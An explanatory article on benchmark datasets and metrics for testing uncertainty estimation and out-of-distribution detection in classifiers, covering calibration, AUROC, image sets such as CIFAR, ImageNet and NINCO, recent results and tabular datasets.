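# Benchmark datasets for testing uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection in classifiers

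## What does it mean to test whether a classifier knows what it does not know?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, a table row or a piece of text, to one class from a fixed list. Most classifiers also give every class a probability, and people who use them tend to treat the highest one as a measure of confidence. Benchmark datasets for uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection are public collections of inputs that researchers use to test whether this confidence falls when the classifier is likely to be wrong, and whether it falls when an input belongs to none of the classes on the list.

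An ordinary classifier must assign every input to one of its classes, so one trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of a toaster as a cat or a dog. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) mentions alternatives such as asking a person, moving to a safe state or giving no prediction. These all depend on a number that separates the inputs a classifier can handle from those it cannot, and the benchmarks test how well that number separates them.

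### From an input to a probability

A neural network first turns the input into a long list of numbers, its features. A last layer then combines the features into one number per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function converts the logits $o_1, o_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_c e^{o_c}}$$

Suppose a network with the classes cat, dog and truck produces the logits 5, 2 and 0 for a photograph. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 94.6% for cat, 4.7% for dog and 0.6% for truck. The highest, 94.6%, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline confidence score in nearly all of this research.

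Suppose that a photograph of a toaster produces the logits 1, −2 and −4. Each is four lower than before, so the support for every class is weaker. But the division cancels the difference, so the probabilities are exactly the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, makes the general point that softmax compares the known classes with one another, and the result need not carry information about whether one of them applies.

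A classifier can also assign a high probability to the wrong class when the input does belong to one of its classes. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the correct labels of the training examples, but it does not determine how confident the network will be on other inputs. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained small networks on handwritten digits and then showed them images of letters from a different dataset. Most of the methods they compared still produced confident predictions of a digit.

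### What can change, and two kinds of uncertainty

Inputs from the same source and classes as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD), and they can differ from the training data in two ways. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes the model was never trained on. For example, an app trained only on trees might receive a picture of a mushroom, which it should decline to classify. Under covariate shift, the inputs belong to the same classes as the training data but look different, such as an oak in thick fog, which the app should still identify.

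Researchers disagree on whether the foggy oak counts as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used suite of image benchmarks, treats a blurred dog as in-distribution because the right answer is still "dog". *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) uses artificially corrupted copies of photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, as the OOD half of its test. Flagging a blurred dog as OOD is therefore a false alarm under the first design and a success under the second. In most image benchmarks, OOD has the narrower meaning that the picture shows none of the trained classes, and it has that meaning below unless otherwise noted.

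Unknown inputs also differ in how far they lie from the known ones. For the tree app, a shrub would be near-OOD and a page of print would be far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues sort the unknown sets in their smaller benchmarks by content. Similarity has no clear meaning across ImageNet's thousand classes, so there they sort the sets by how difficult they are for existing detectors, and "near" partly means "difficult to detect".

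A second pair of terms distinguishes sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. A hastily written digit may be a 1 or a 7, and careful readers will disagree about it even if the training set is larger. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Someone who has never seen a 7 with a bar through it may hesitate at the first one, but a few examples remove the doubt. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark study, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) call an input from an unseen distribution the prototypical case of ignorance, which is why researchers so often use OOD detection to judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

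Some methods try to compute the two separately. Imagine ten networks whose average prediction for the digit is 50% for 1 and 50% for 7. If each of the ten gives 50:50, they agree that the digit is ambiguous. If five are certain of a 1 and five are certain of a 7, the average is the same but the doubt comes from disagreement between models. The usual formula takes the entropy of the average prediction, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and splits it:

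total entropy = average entropy of the single predictions + disagreement between them

The first term measures aleatoric uncertainty and the second measures epistemic uncertainty. In the example, the total is 1 bit in both cases. All of it is aleatoric when the ten networks make the same uncertain prediction, and all of it is epistemic when they predict different classes with full confidence.

The separation works poorly on real data. Mucsányi and colleagues applied the formula to twelve methods on ImageNet, and the epistemic and aleatoric estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method, so images that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they used a related decomposition to estimate that this unavoidable correlation is 0.45 or less. A score labelled "epistemic"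 may therefore measure much the same thing as one labelled "aleatoric".

### Calibration

Three different tests are called tests of reliability: calibration, failure detection and new-class detection. A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct, so about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Testing calibration requires inputs with correct labels. The test works on ordinary test data and on covariate-shifted data, but not on inputs from unknown classes, because none of the labels the classifier can choose is correct.

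The common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its number of predictions $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, which fall into two bins. The upper bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, and 51 of them (85%) are right. The lower bin holds 40 with an average confidence of 70%, and 28 of them (70%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

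ECE depends on how the predictions are binned, so two papers can publish different figures for the same network. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses 15 bins of equal width, a common choice, while Ovadia and colleagues point out that bins with equal numbers of predictions keep the estimation error about constant. A more basic weakness is that a useless classifier can have an ECE of zero. If half the test images show cats and half show dogs, a program that always answers "50% cat, 50% dog" gets that score without telling the two apart.

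The Brier score avoids that trap. For one input and $K$ classes it is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - y_k)^2$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The tester averages it over the test set, and lower is better. The 50:50 program scores 0.25 on every image, against 0 for a program that is always certain and right. For the photograph with 94.6% on "cat", the score is about 0.002 if it shows a cat and 0.60 if it shows a dog. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. On the other hand it mixes accuracy with calibration in a single number, and Ovadia and colleagues note that it is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. Some papers also leave out the division by $K$, which for ten classes makes the figure ten times as large.

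### Failure detection and abstention

Failure detection is the task of flagging the inputs a model gets wrong, whatever the cause. It too needs correct labels, because the tester must mark each prediction right or wrong before checking whether the wrong ones have lower confidence. A well-calibrated model can still fail at this task. The 50:50 program is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which answers are wrong. A badly calibrated model can also succeed. If a network has 99% confidence in all its correct answers and 98% in all its mistakes, it is badly calibrated if it makes many mistakes, but a threshold between the two values separates the mistakes from the correct answers.

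In practice, a system uses such a threshold to abstain, withholding any prediction whose confidence falls below it. Coverage is the share of inputs that still get an answer, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system answers eight out of ten test questions and gets one of the eight wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 12.5%.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, extend the definition to a test set that also contains unknown inputs. Any answer to an unknown input is a failure, so

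$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers on ID inputs} + \text{answers on OOD inputs}}{\text{all answers}}$$

If the same system also answers two unknown inputs, the risk rises to (1 + 2) / 10 = 30%. Coverage stays at 80% because it includes only known inputs here. Moving the threshold from strict to lenient traces a curve of risk against coverage. The area under that curve summarises the results across all thresholds, and a smaller area is better. Hofman and colleagues instead plot accuracy against the share of rejected inputs, so a larger area is better.

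A simpler measure is how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, but it can mislead because it does not account for how many predictions are wrong. In the comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, two methods clearly led on this measure but not on abstention, because their accuracy was lower.

The choice of test inputs matters as much as the choice of formula. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticises testing for failures only on new classes. In most applications, a classifier will also fail on inputs from familiar classes that look different from the training examples, and such a test leaves those failures out.

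### New-class detection

New-class detection is the task of flagging inputs that belong to none of the trained classes. Testing it requires an ID test set and a second set of unknown inputs. The test uses only the labels "known" and "unknown", but someone has to make sure that the second set contains none of the trained classes. The detector gives each input $x$ a score $S(x)$, where a high score here means "known".

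The main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The name refers to a plot, but the area has a direct meaning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\bigl(S(x_{\text{ID}}) > S(x_{\text{OOD}})\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\bigl(S(x_{\text{ID}}) = S(x_{\text{OOD}})\bigr)$$

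In an invented example of the calculation, five known inputs have scores of 0.98, 0.91, 0.84, 0.72 and 0.55, and four unknown inputs have scores of 0.88, 0.60, 0.47 and 0.31.

| Score of known input | Unknown scores below it | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.88, 0.60, 0.47, 0.31 | 4 |
| 0.91 | 0.88, 0.60, 0.47, 0.31 | 4 |
| 0.84 | 0.60, 0.47, 0.31 | 3 |
| 0.72 | 0.60, 0.47, 0.31 | 3 |
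| 0.55 | 0.47, 0.31 | 2 |

There are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs, and 16 are in the right order, so the AUROC is 80%. Random scores would give 50% on average. If the unknown input at 0.60 had scored 0.55 instead, it would have tied with the last known input. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC would have been 16.5 out of 20, or 82.5%. Halving all nine scores would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

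A system in use needs one particular threshold, and FPR@95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, describes the result of one. The tester sets the threshold $\tau$ so that 95% of ID inputs reach it, then counts the unknown inputs that get through:

$$\text{FPR@95} = \frac{\text{number of OOD inputs with } S(x) \ge \tau}{\text{number of OOD inputs}}$$

Accepting four of the five known inputs would reach only 80%, short of the required 95%, so the threshold must drop to 0.55 to accept all five. Two of the four unknown inputs, at 0.88 and 0.60, score above that threshold, so FPR@95 is 50%. Without the known input at 0.55, the threshold would rise to 0.72 and FPR@95 would fall to 25%. A single image matters far less in real test sets, which hold thousands, but the lowest-scoring 5% of known inputs still determine the threshold.

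FPR@95 has two definitions, depending on which class a paper counts as positive, so readers should check which one a paper uses. Bitterwolf and colleagues treat ID as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so the detector must flag 95% of the unknown inputs, and the false positives are known inputs that it wrongly flags. In the small example, the detector must flag all four unknown inputs, including the one at 0.88, so it also flags the known inputs at 0.84, 0.72 and 0.55. That is three of the five known inputs, or 60%, compared with 50% under the other definition.

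The AUROC is 80% either way. The area under the precision-recall curve, another common summary, depends on which class is treated as positive. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) reports it both ways, as do Bitterwolf and colleagues, whose two values for one network with the MSP score are 97.2% and 60.2%. Whether a high score means "known" or "unknown" is a separate convention. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, a high score means "unknown", which causes no problems as long as a paper is consistent.

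The *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan* paper uses AUROC to measure how well a score separates correct from wrong predictions, and also how well it separates ID from OOD inputs. These two measures can favour different models, as Li and colleagues found with two networks trained on the same images, so an AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which two groups it compares.

### The methods that later results compare

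A detector combines a particular network with a method for computing a score. The simplest methods use only the logits. MSP takes the highest softmax probability, Max-Logit takes the largest logit, and the energy score takes $\log \sum_c e^{o_c}$, the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. Max-Logit and the energy score keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. MSP is 94.6% for both photographs above, whereas Max-Logit falls from 5 to 1 and the energy score from about 5.06 to 1.06.

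Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant, chosen on held-out data, before applying softmax. A constant of 2 would lower the 94.6% to 76.6% but keep the classes in the same order, so accuracy would not change. ODIN combines temperature scaling with a very small change to the input in the direction that raises the top probability, on the assumption that this probability rises more for known inputs than for unknown ones.

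Other methods look at the features. The Mahalanobis method computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class in the training set, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary around those averages. Its score for an input with features $h$ is the negative distance to the closest class:

$$S(x) = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)$$

The nearest-neighbour method makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It scales the feature vectors to equal length and measures the distance from the input to its $K$-th closest training example. Bitterwolf and colleagues set $K$ to 1,000. ViM (virtual-logit matching) finds the directions in which training features mainly vary and measures how much of a new feature vector lies outside them. It converts this part into the logit of an extra, imaginary class and treats a high probability for that class as a sign that the input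 is unknown.

The remaining methods average several predictions for the same input. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, each time with a different random part switched off. Variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, and draws from those ranges at each prediction. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit.

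### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark tests all methods on the same data. Zhang and colleagues built a typical one around CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Part | Purpose | CIFAR-10 benchmark in OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Fits the network | 50,000 photographs |
| ID test set | Supplies the known inputs and measures accuracy | 9,000 other photographs of the same ten classes |
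| Near-OOD test sets | Supply similar unknown inputs | Photographs of other objects, from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet |
| Far-OOD test sets | Supply dissimilar unknown inputs | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes |
| Tuning data | Chooses a method's adjustable settings | 1,000 known photographs, and 1,000 unknown ones from 20 classes that the test sets leave out |
| Score | Compares the methods | Mainly AUROC, averaged within the near and far groups and over three training runs |

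The tuning data must be separate from the test data, or a method's settings can be fitted to the same unknown inputs used to test it. Some methods also train on examples of unknown inputs, and the classes of those examples must not appear in the test. To test for covariate shift, Zhang and colleagues add corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs of the trained classes to their ImageNet benchmarks and count them as known inputs, so a detector that flags them as unknown scores lower.

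The last step, averaging, can hide large differences between classes. NINCO, the test set that Bitterwolf and colleagues built for ImageNet classifiers, has 5,879 photographs in 64 unknown classes, and its main score is the mean FPR@95 over those classes. Their best detector, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) with the Mahalanobis score, reached a mean of 27.5%. For one class, the Galápagos fur seal, it accepted 98% of the photographs as known, often classifying the animal as a sea lion.

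## Which image datasets are used, and what does each one test?

Nearly all image benchmarks use the same few public datasets, most of which researchers originally built to train or test ordinary classifiers. A dataset counts as "unknown" only when the classifier being tested was trained on something else. CIFAR-100, for example, supplies the known classes in one standard benchmark and unknown classes in another. The table lists the main datasets, roughly from the smallest images to the largest.

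| Dataset | What it shows | Images | Usual role |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in 10 classes, 28 × 28 grey pixels | 60,000 training, 10,000 test | Known classes; far-OOD for CIFAR |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags in 10 classes, same format | 60,000 training, 10,000 test | Unknown for MNIST |
| notMNIST | Letters A to J in many typefaces, same format | About 19,000 in the hand-cleaned part | Unknown for MNIST |
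| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles in 10 classes, 32 × 32 colour pixels | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | Known classes; near-OOD for CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants, people and objects in 100 classes, same format | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | Known classes; near-OOD for CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN | Digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, 32 × 32 colour pixels | 26,032 test | Far-OOD for CIFAR |
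| Tiny ImageNet | 200 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 10,000 test | Near-OOD for CIFAR |
| Textures | 47 kinds of surface, such as striped or cracked | 5,640 | Far-OOD for CIFAR and ImageNet |
| Places365 | Indoor and outdoor scenes of 365 kinds | 36,500 test | Far-OOD for CIFAR |
| ImageNet-1K | Photographs of objects and animals in 1,000 classes | About 1.2 million training, 50,000 validation | Known classes |
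| iNaturalist (subset) | Wild plants | 10,000 | Far-OOD for ImageNet |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs from the Open Images collection | 17,632 | Far-OOD for ImageNet |
| SSB-hard | 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger parent of ImageNet-1K | 49,000 | Near-OOD for ImageNet |
| NINCO | 64 hand-checked classes | 5,879 | Near-OOD for ImageNet |

### MNIST and its partners

MNIST is so small that a network learns it in minutes, and ordinary classifiers get more than 99% of its test digits right. Researchers mostly use it for quick checks and for methods that are too slow for larger networks. Fashion-MNIST and notMNIST images have the same size and format as MNIST images, so an MNIST classifier can process them without conversion.

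*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark suite, classes Fashion-MNIST and notMNIST as near-OOD for MNIST because they share its background style. A Fashion-MNIST sneaker therefore counts as near a handwritten 7, although the only similarity is a light shape on a dark background. The letters in notMNIST are also close to digits in meaning, and in some typefaces an I looks just like a 1. Version 1.5 drops the MNIST benchmark and uses the digits only as out-of-distribution inputs for CIFAR classifiers.

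A tester can also split one dataset into known and unknown classes. Yang and colleagues include an MNIST test in which the network trains on six digits and must flag the other four, with results averaged over five splits. They divide CIFAR-10 in the same way, CIFAR-100 into 50 known and 50 unknown classes, and Tiny ImageNet into 20 known and 180 unknown. The known and unknown images come from the same source, so they differ only in content. Zhang and colleagues consider such tests less representative of real applications because the classifier has fewer classes than usual.

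### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

CIFAR-10 covers ten broad classes, such as cat, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 divides the same number of training images among 100 narrower classes, which leaves 500 examples per class instead of 5,000. When Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on each dataset, it classified 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only 77% of the CIFAR-100 ones. It is harder to build a detector on a network that is often uncertain about known classes, and the AUROC of MSP on the near-OOD sets falls from 88.0% for CIFAR-10 to 80.3% for CIFAR-100.

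CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have different classes, but both come from Tiny Images, a large set of thumbnails from the web. Their pictures therefore differ in subject but are almost the same in size and style. A CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100 has to recognise that a wolf is not a dog, without clues from a different camera or background. Tiny ImageNet adds more objects and animals from another source. SVHN, Textures and Places365 contain digits, surfaces and scenes, which differ from the CIFAR classes in both meaning and appearance.

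### Why digits against photographs is an easy test

MNIST images are greyscale handwritten digits on a black background. Their average pixel has about 13% of full brightness, compared with about 47% in CIFAR-10. When a tester converts an MNIST image to colour, its red, green and blue values are equal at every pixel. A program that flagged every image with this property would catch all the digits and wrongly flag only the few black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs, without recognising what any image shows.

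SVHN's house numbers are in colour, so that rule fails, but other simple cues remain. A typical SVHN image has a few flat areas of colour and sharp edges in the middle. Pictures in Textures repeat a pattern across the whole frame, with no object in front of a background. A detector that relies on these cues can score well without recognising that a class is new. Zhang and colleagues excluded two older sets, resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of the scene collection LSUN, because the resizing left visible artefacts that made detection trivial.

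In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted a linear detector for ImageNet. It averaged 98.91% AUROC on unknown datasets it had seen samples from and 91.65% on those it had not. Even with larger images, then, part of the higher score came from recognising the dataset.

Recent systems distinguish MNIST digits from CIFAR images almost perfectly. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to compare each image with the names of known classes and of other things. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, its AUROC is 100.00% on MNIST but 91.81% on CIFAR-100, and at the usual threshold the method accepts 37% of the CIFAR-100 images as known. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, its AUROC is 99.97% on MNIST and 84.19% on CIFAR-10.

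Ordinary classifiers with simple scores do much worse than a brightness rule would suggest. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, MSP on CIFAR-100 averages only 77.8% over the four far-OOD sets. A detector that scores poorly on digits has a serious weakness, but a high score is weak evidence that it will detect an unfamiliar animal.

### ImageNet-1K and its partners

The classes of ImageNet-1K include more than a hundred breeds of dog, and its photographs are large enough to show detail. Public networks trained on it are easy to obtain, so researchers can test a detector without training anything. Its unknown sets pose quite different problems:

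- The iNaturalist subset contains wild plants. ImageNet has few plant classes, so these photographs seldom resemble a known class closely.
- Textures contains close-ups of surfaces. Many have no clear object, but a honeycomb or a woven fabric can resemble part of one.
- OpenImage-O covers varied subjects, which makes it a broad test of everyday photographs.
- SSB-hard takes its classes from ImageNet-21K, so the known and unknown pictures have a common source, as in the pairing of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.
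- NINCO contains individual animals, plants, foods and objects, and its makers checked each photograph for known classes.

The newest addition, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), started with 2,597 ImageNet validation photographs that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators judged each picture separately, using reverse image search and an AI-written description, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They kept the 655 pictures, from 522 classes, for which they could name an object outside ImageNet's list. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. People accepted every one of these pictures as an example of a known class when ImageNet was built, so the set consists of images that are easy to confuse with known classes.

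A set of 655 images is small, but large enough for a useful average. If a detector accepts a share $p$ of unknown images, the standard error of that share over $n$ images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

For $n = 655$ the limit is 1.95 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is less than 4 points. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing 655 images from the larger sets. The average over the draws stayed within 0.13 points of the full result.

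### How OpenOOD v1.5 combines the sets

Zhang and colleagues built four standard benchmarks from these collections.

| Known classes | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

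ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K for researchers who lack the compute to train on the full dataset. It is easily confused with Tiny ImageNet, which also has 200 classes but uses a different selection of classes and much smaller images. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake et al., 2025) uses the two names as synonyms, although its out-of-distribution test sets are the ones used with ImageNet-200.

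For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues removed images that showed known classes. They removed 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet, about 12% of its test images, and set aside another 1,000 for tuning, which leaves about 7,800. They also removed 1,305 from Places365, where a harbour scene, for instance, can contain a ship, leaving 35,195. The counts vary slightly between versions. Yang and colleagues give 1,207 for Tiny ImageNet. That number rises to 2,502 when CIFAR-100 supplies the known classes, because its longer list of classes overlaps with more images.

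For ImageNet-1K, the suite uses 45,000 of the 50,000 validation images as known inputs and the other 5,000 for tuning. It also takes 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for tuning. Each dataset counts equally in its group's average, so NINCO, with 5,879 photographs, has the same weight as SSB-hard, with 49,000.

### What "near" and "far" mean

Zhang and colleagues grouped the CIFAR sets by content and expected the far group to be easier. With MSP, the far group is easier for CIFAR-10 (90.7%, against 88.0% for the near group) but harder for CIFAR-100 (77.8%, against 80.3%). Results can contradict the expectation because the grouping does not depend on the scores.

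The ImageNet datasets are grouped by how well existing detectors did on them, and the near sets are those on which detectors did poorly. Zhang and colleagues then report a large gap in AUROC between the groups as a sign that they differ in difficulty, which is circular because that gap defined the groups. For the same reason, calling NINCO "near" cannot explain a poor result on it, since the label only means that detectors have done poorly there.

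Grouping the hard datasets separately keeps high scores on easy ones from masking failures in the average, and SSB-hard does share a source with the known images. But difficulty depends on the detector as well as the dataset. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports results for each far-OOD set separately, using ResNet-50, a larger network in the same family as ResNet-18. With MSP, iNaturalist is the easiest of the three (88.4% AUROC) and Textures the hardest (82.4%). With the Mahalanobis score, Textures is the easiest (89.8%) and iNaturalist the hardest (63.7%).

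The groups also change over time. In 2022, Yang and colleagues listed only Textures, MNIST and SVHN as far-OOD for ImageNet. In version 1.5, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O are also far-OOD. Newer results from Rozumnyi and colleagues would support another grouping. On the three most accurate of their eight models, the best detector misses a larger share of Textures, a far set, than of NINCO, a near one. For the most accurate model, a large vision transformer called EVA02-L, it misses 21.2% of Textures and 16.9% of NINCO. Textures is difficult partly because some of its images contain known objects. On a cleaned sample of 288 Textures images, the miss rate falls to 9.7%.

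Other papers use "near-OOD" and "far-OOD" differently. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes all the OpenOOD groups as differing in semantic distance. That is true of the CIFAR groups, but Zhang and colleagues formed the ImageNet groups another way. *MM++* (2026) lists NINCO as far-OOD and places corrupted and restyled pictures of known classes in the near-OOD group. Two scores for "near-OOD on ImageNet" are therefore comparable only if both papers name the same datasets.

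### Sets for changed appearance and for human disagreement

Several collections test whether accuracy and calibration survive a covariate shift, and whether a detector mistakes a change of style for a new class.

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and fog, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same to the CIFAR-10 test images. Because the severity is known, a tester can plot how quickly accuracy falls as it increases and whether confidence falls too. ImageNet-C has 75 damaged copies of every validation image, so Zhang and colleagues use a sample of 10,000, with about 133 for each combination of damage and severity.

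ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, the same 200 as in ImageNet-200. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 black-and-white drawings for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The drawings lack colour and much of the texture found in photographs, so a network has to rely on shape. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible, so it tests how much a result depends on one particular set of test images.

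CIFAR-10H records about 50 people's labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If 30 people see a cat in a blurry image and 20 see a dog, the entropy of their answers is 0.97 bits, compared with zero when all 50 agree. A tester can check whether a model's aleatoric uncertainty is high for the same images that divided people, or whether its probabilities for this image are close to 60% and 40%. The ordinary CIFAR-10 label would be just "cat", and a model scored against it would do better with 99% confidence in "cat" than with 60%.

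People agree almost completely on most CIFAR-10 images, so a model's score on CIFAR-10H depends largely on a minority of ambiguous ones. CIFAR-10H also contains no unknown classes, so a model can match human uncertainty on every image in it and still label a house number as a truck with full confidence.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *AOE*) and Denipitiyage and colleagues compare many methods on the three smaller OpenOOD benchmarks, using ResNet-18. The table gives the highest average AUROC in their main results. "Outlier images" are the examples of unknown inputs that some methods use in training.

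| Known classes | Group | MSP | Best without outlier images | Best with outlier images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 81.5% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 85.3% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1% | 93.9% | 89.8% |

Training with outlier images helps most on the near group for CIFAR-100, where methods without them barely improve on MSP. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the suite's outlier images come from other ImageNet classes and resemble the Tiny ImageNet pictures in the test. On the far group for ImageNet-200, training with outlier images gives a lower score than MSP. Progress on that group has also been slow, since one method had already reached 94.5% in Zhang and colleagues' 2023 results. The 86.6% for CIFAR-100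 is uncertain because the standard deviation between training runs is almost four points.

Larger networks do much better on ImageNet-1K. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on each model and dataset. The table shows the best result for ResNet-50 and for EVA02-L, which has about twelve times as many parameters and was trained on much more data.

| Unknown set | ResNet-50: AUROC | ResNet-50: FPR@95 | EVA02-L: AUROC | EVA02-L: FPR@95 |
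|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (far) | 93.8% | 31.4% | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 91.9% | 44.9% | 98.8% | 5.8% |
| Textures (far) | 91.2% | 33.7% | 94.1% | 21.2% |
| NINCO (near) | 86.5% | 59.4% | 96.7% | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard (near) | 78.3% | 73.1% | 92.7% | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.2% | 80.2% | 84.2% | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic. Each comes from the detector that scored best on that test set, whereas a real system must use one chosen in advance. EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the SSB-hard classes, so its training data probably included some of the "unknown" classes.

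Even with that allowance, iNaturalist is nearly saturated, so a better detector can hardly score higher. OpenImage-O is not far behind, and MNIST against CIFAR is fully saturated. Yang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a rise from 99.2% to 99.4% on such tests had little value. NINCO looks nearly solved when measured by AUROC, but the best detector still mistakes one in six of its photographs for known classes. SSB-hard and the CIFAR-100 benchmark leave more room for improvement.

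Fi-ImageNet-1k is the hardest dataset in this comparison. The best ordinary classifier, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, has an FPR@95 of 64.4%. Systems that compare images with text can do better if they have names for possible unknown classes. When Rozumnyi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for 20 close relatives of every ImageNet class and added these names to the comparison, the best FPR@95 fell to 51.3%. When they instead supplied the correct names of the 522 unknown classes, it fell to 6.0%. The network could distinguish most of the pictures when given the correct names, but in use those names would not be available in advance.

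## Which tabular datasets are used, and how is an unknown row made?

To test a tabular classifier, testers have to make unknown rows out of the table itself or find a second table with the same columns, because each column has its own meaning. A classifier that expects a person's age, education and working hours cannot use a row of wine measurements. If a tester put the wine's alcohol content of 12% into the age column, it would mean an age of 12. By contrast, a tester can shrink any colour photograph to 32 × 32 pixels and give it to a CIFAR classifier, so the house numbers in SVHN can serve as unknown inputs for a network trained on animals and vehicles.

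### The tables in common use

Most of the small tables come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. Two larger collections, MIMIC from one hospital in Boston and eICU from many hospitals across the United States, hold intensive care records. The counts below for MIMIC and eICU include only the adult stays of at least 48 hours selected for *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020), which tests uncertainty methods on medical tables.

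| Table | What a row describes | What the classifier predicts | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine Quality | 11 chemical measurements of a wine | High or low quality | 6,497 |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin (original version) | 9 visual scores of a cell sample | Benign or malignant | 699 |
| Adult | 14 census answers of a US adult | Income above $50,000 or not | 48,842 |
| Covertype | 54 features of a small patch of forest | One of 7 forest types | 581,012 |
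| MIMIC-III | The first 48 hours in intensive care | Death in hospital or not | 21,139 |
| eICU | The same | The same | 38,072 |

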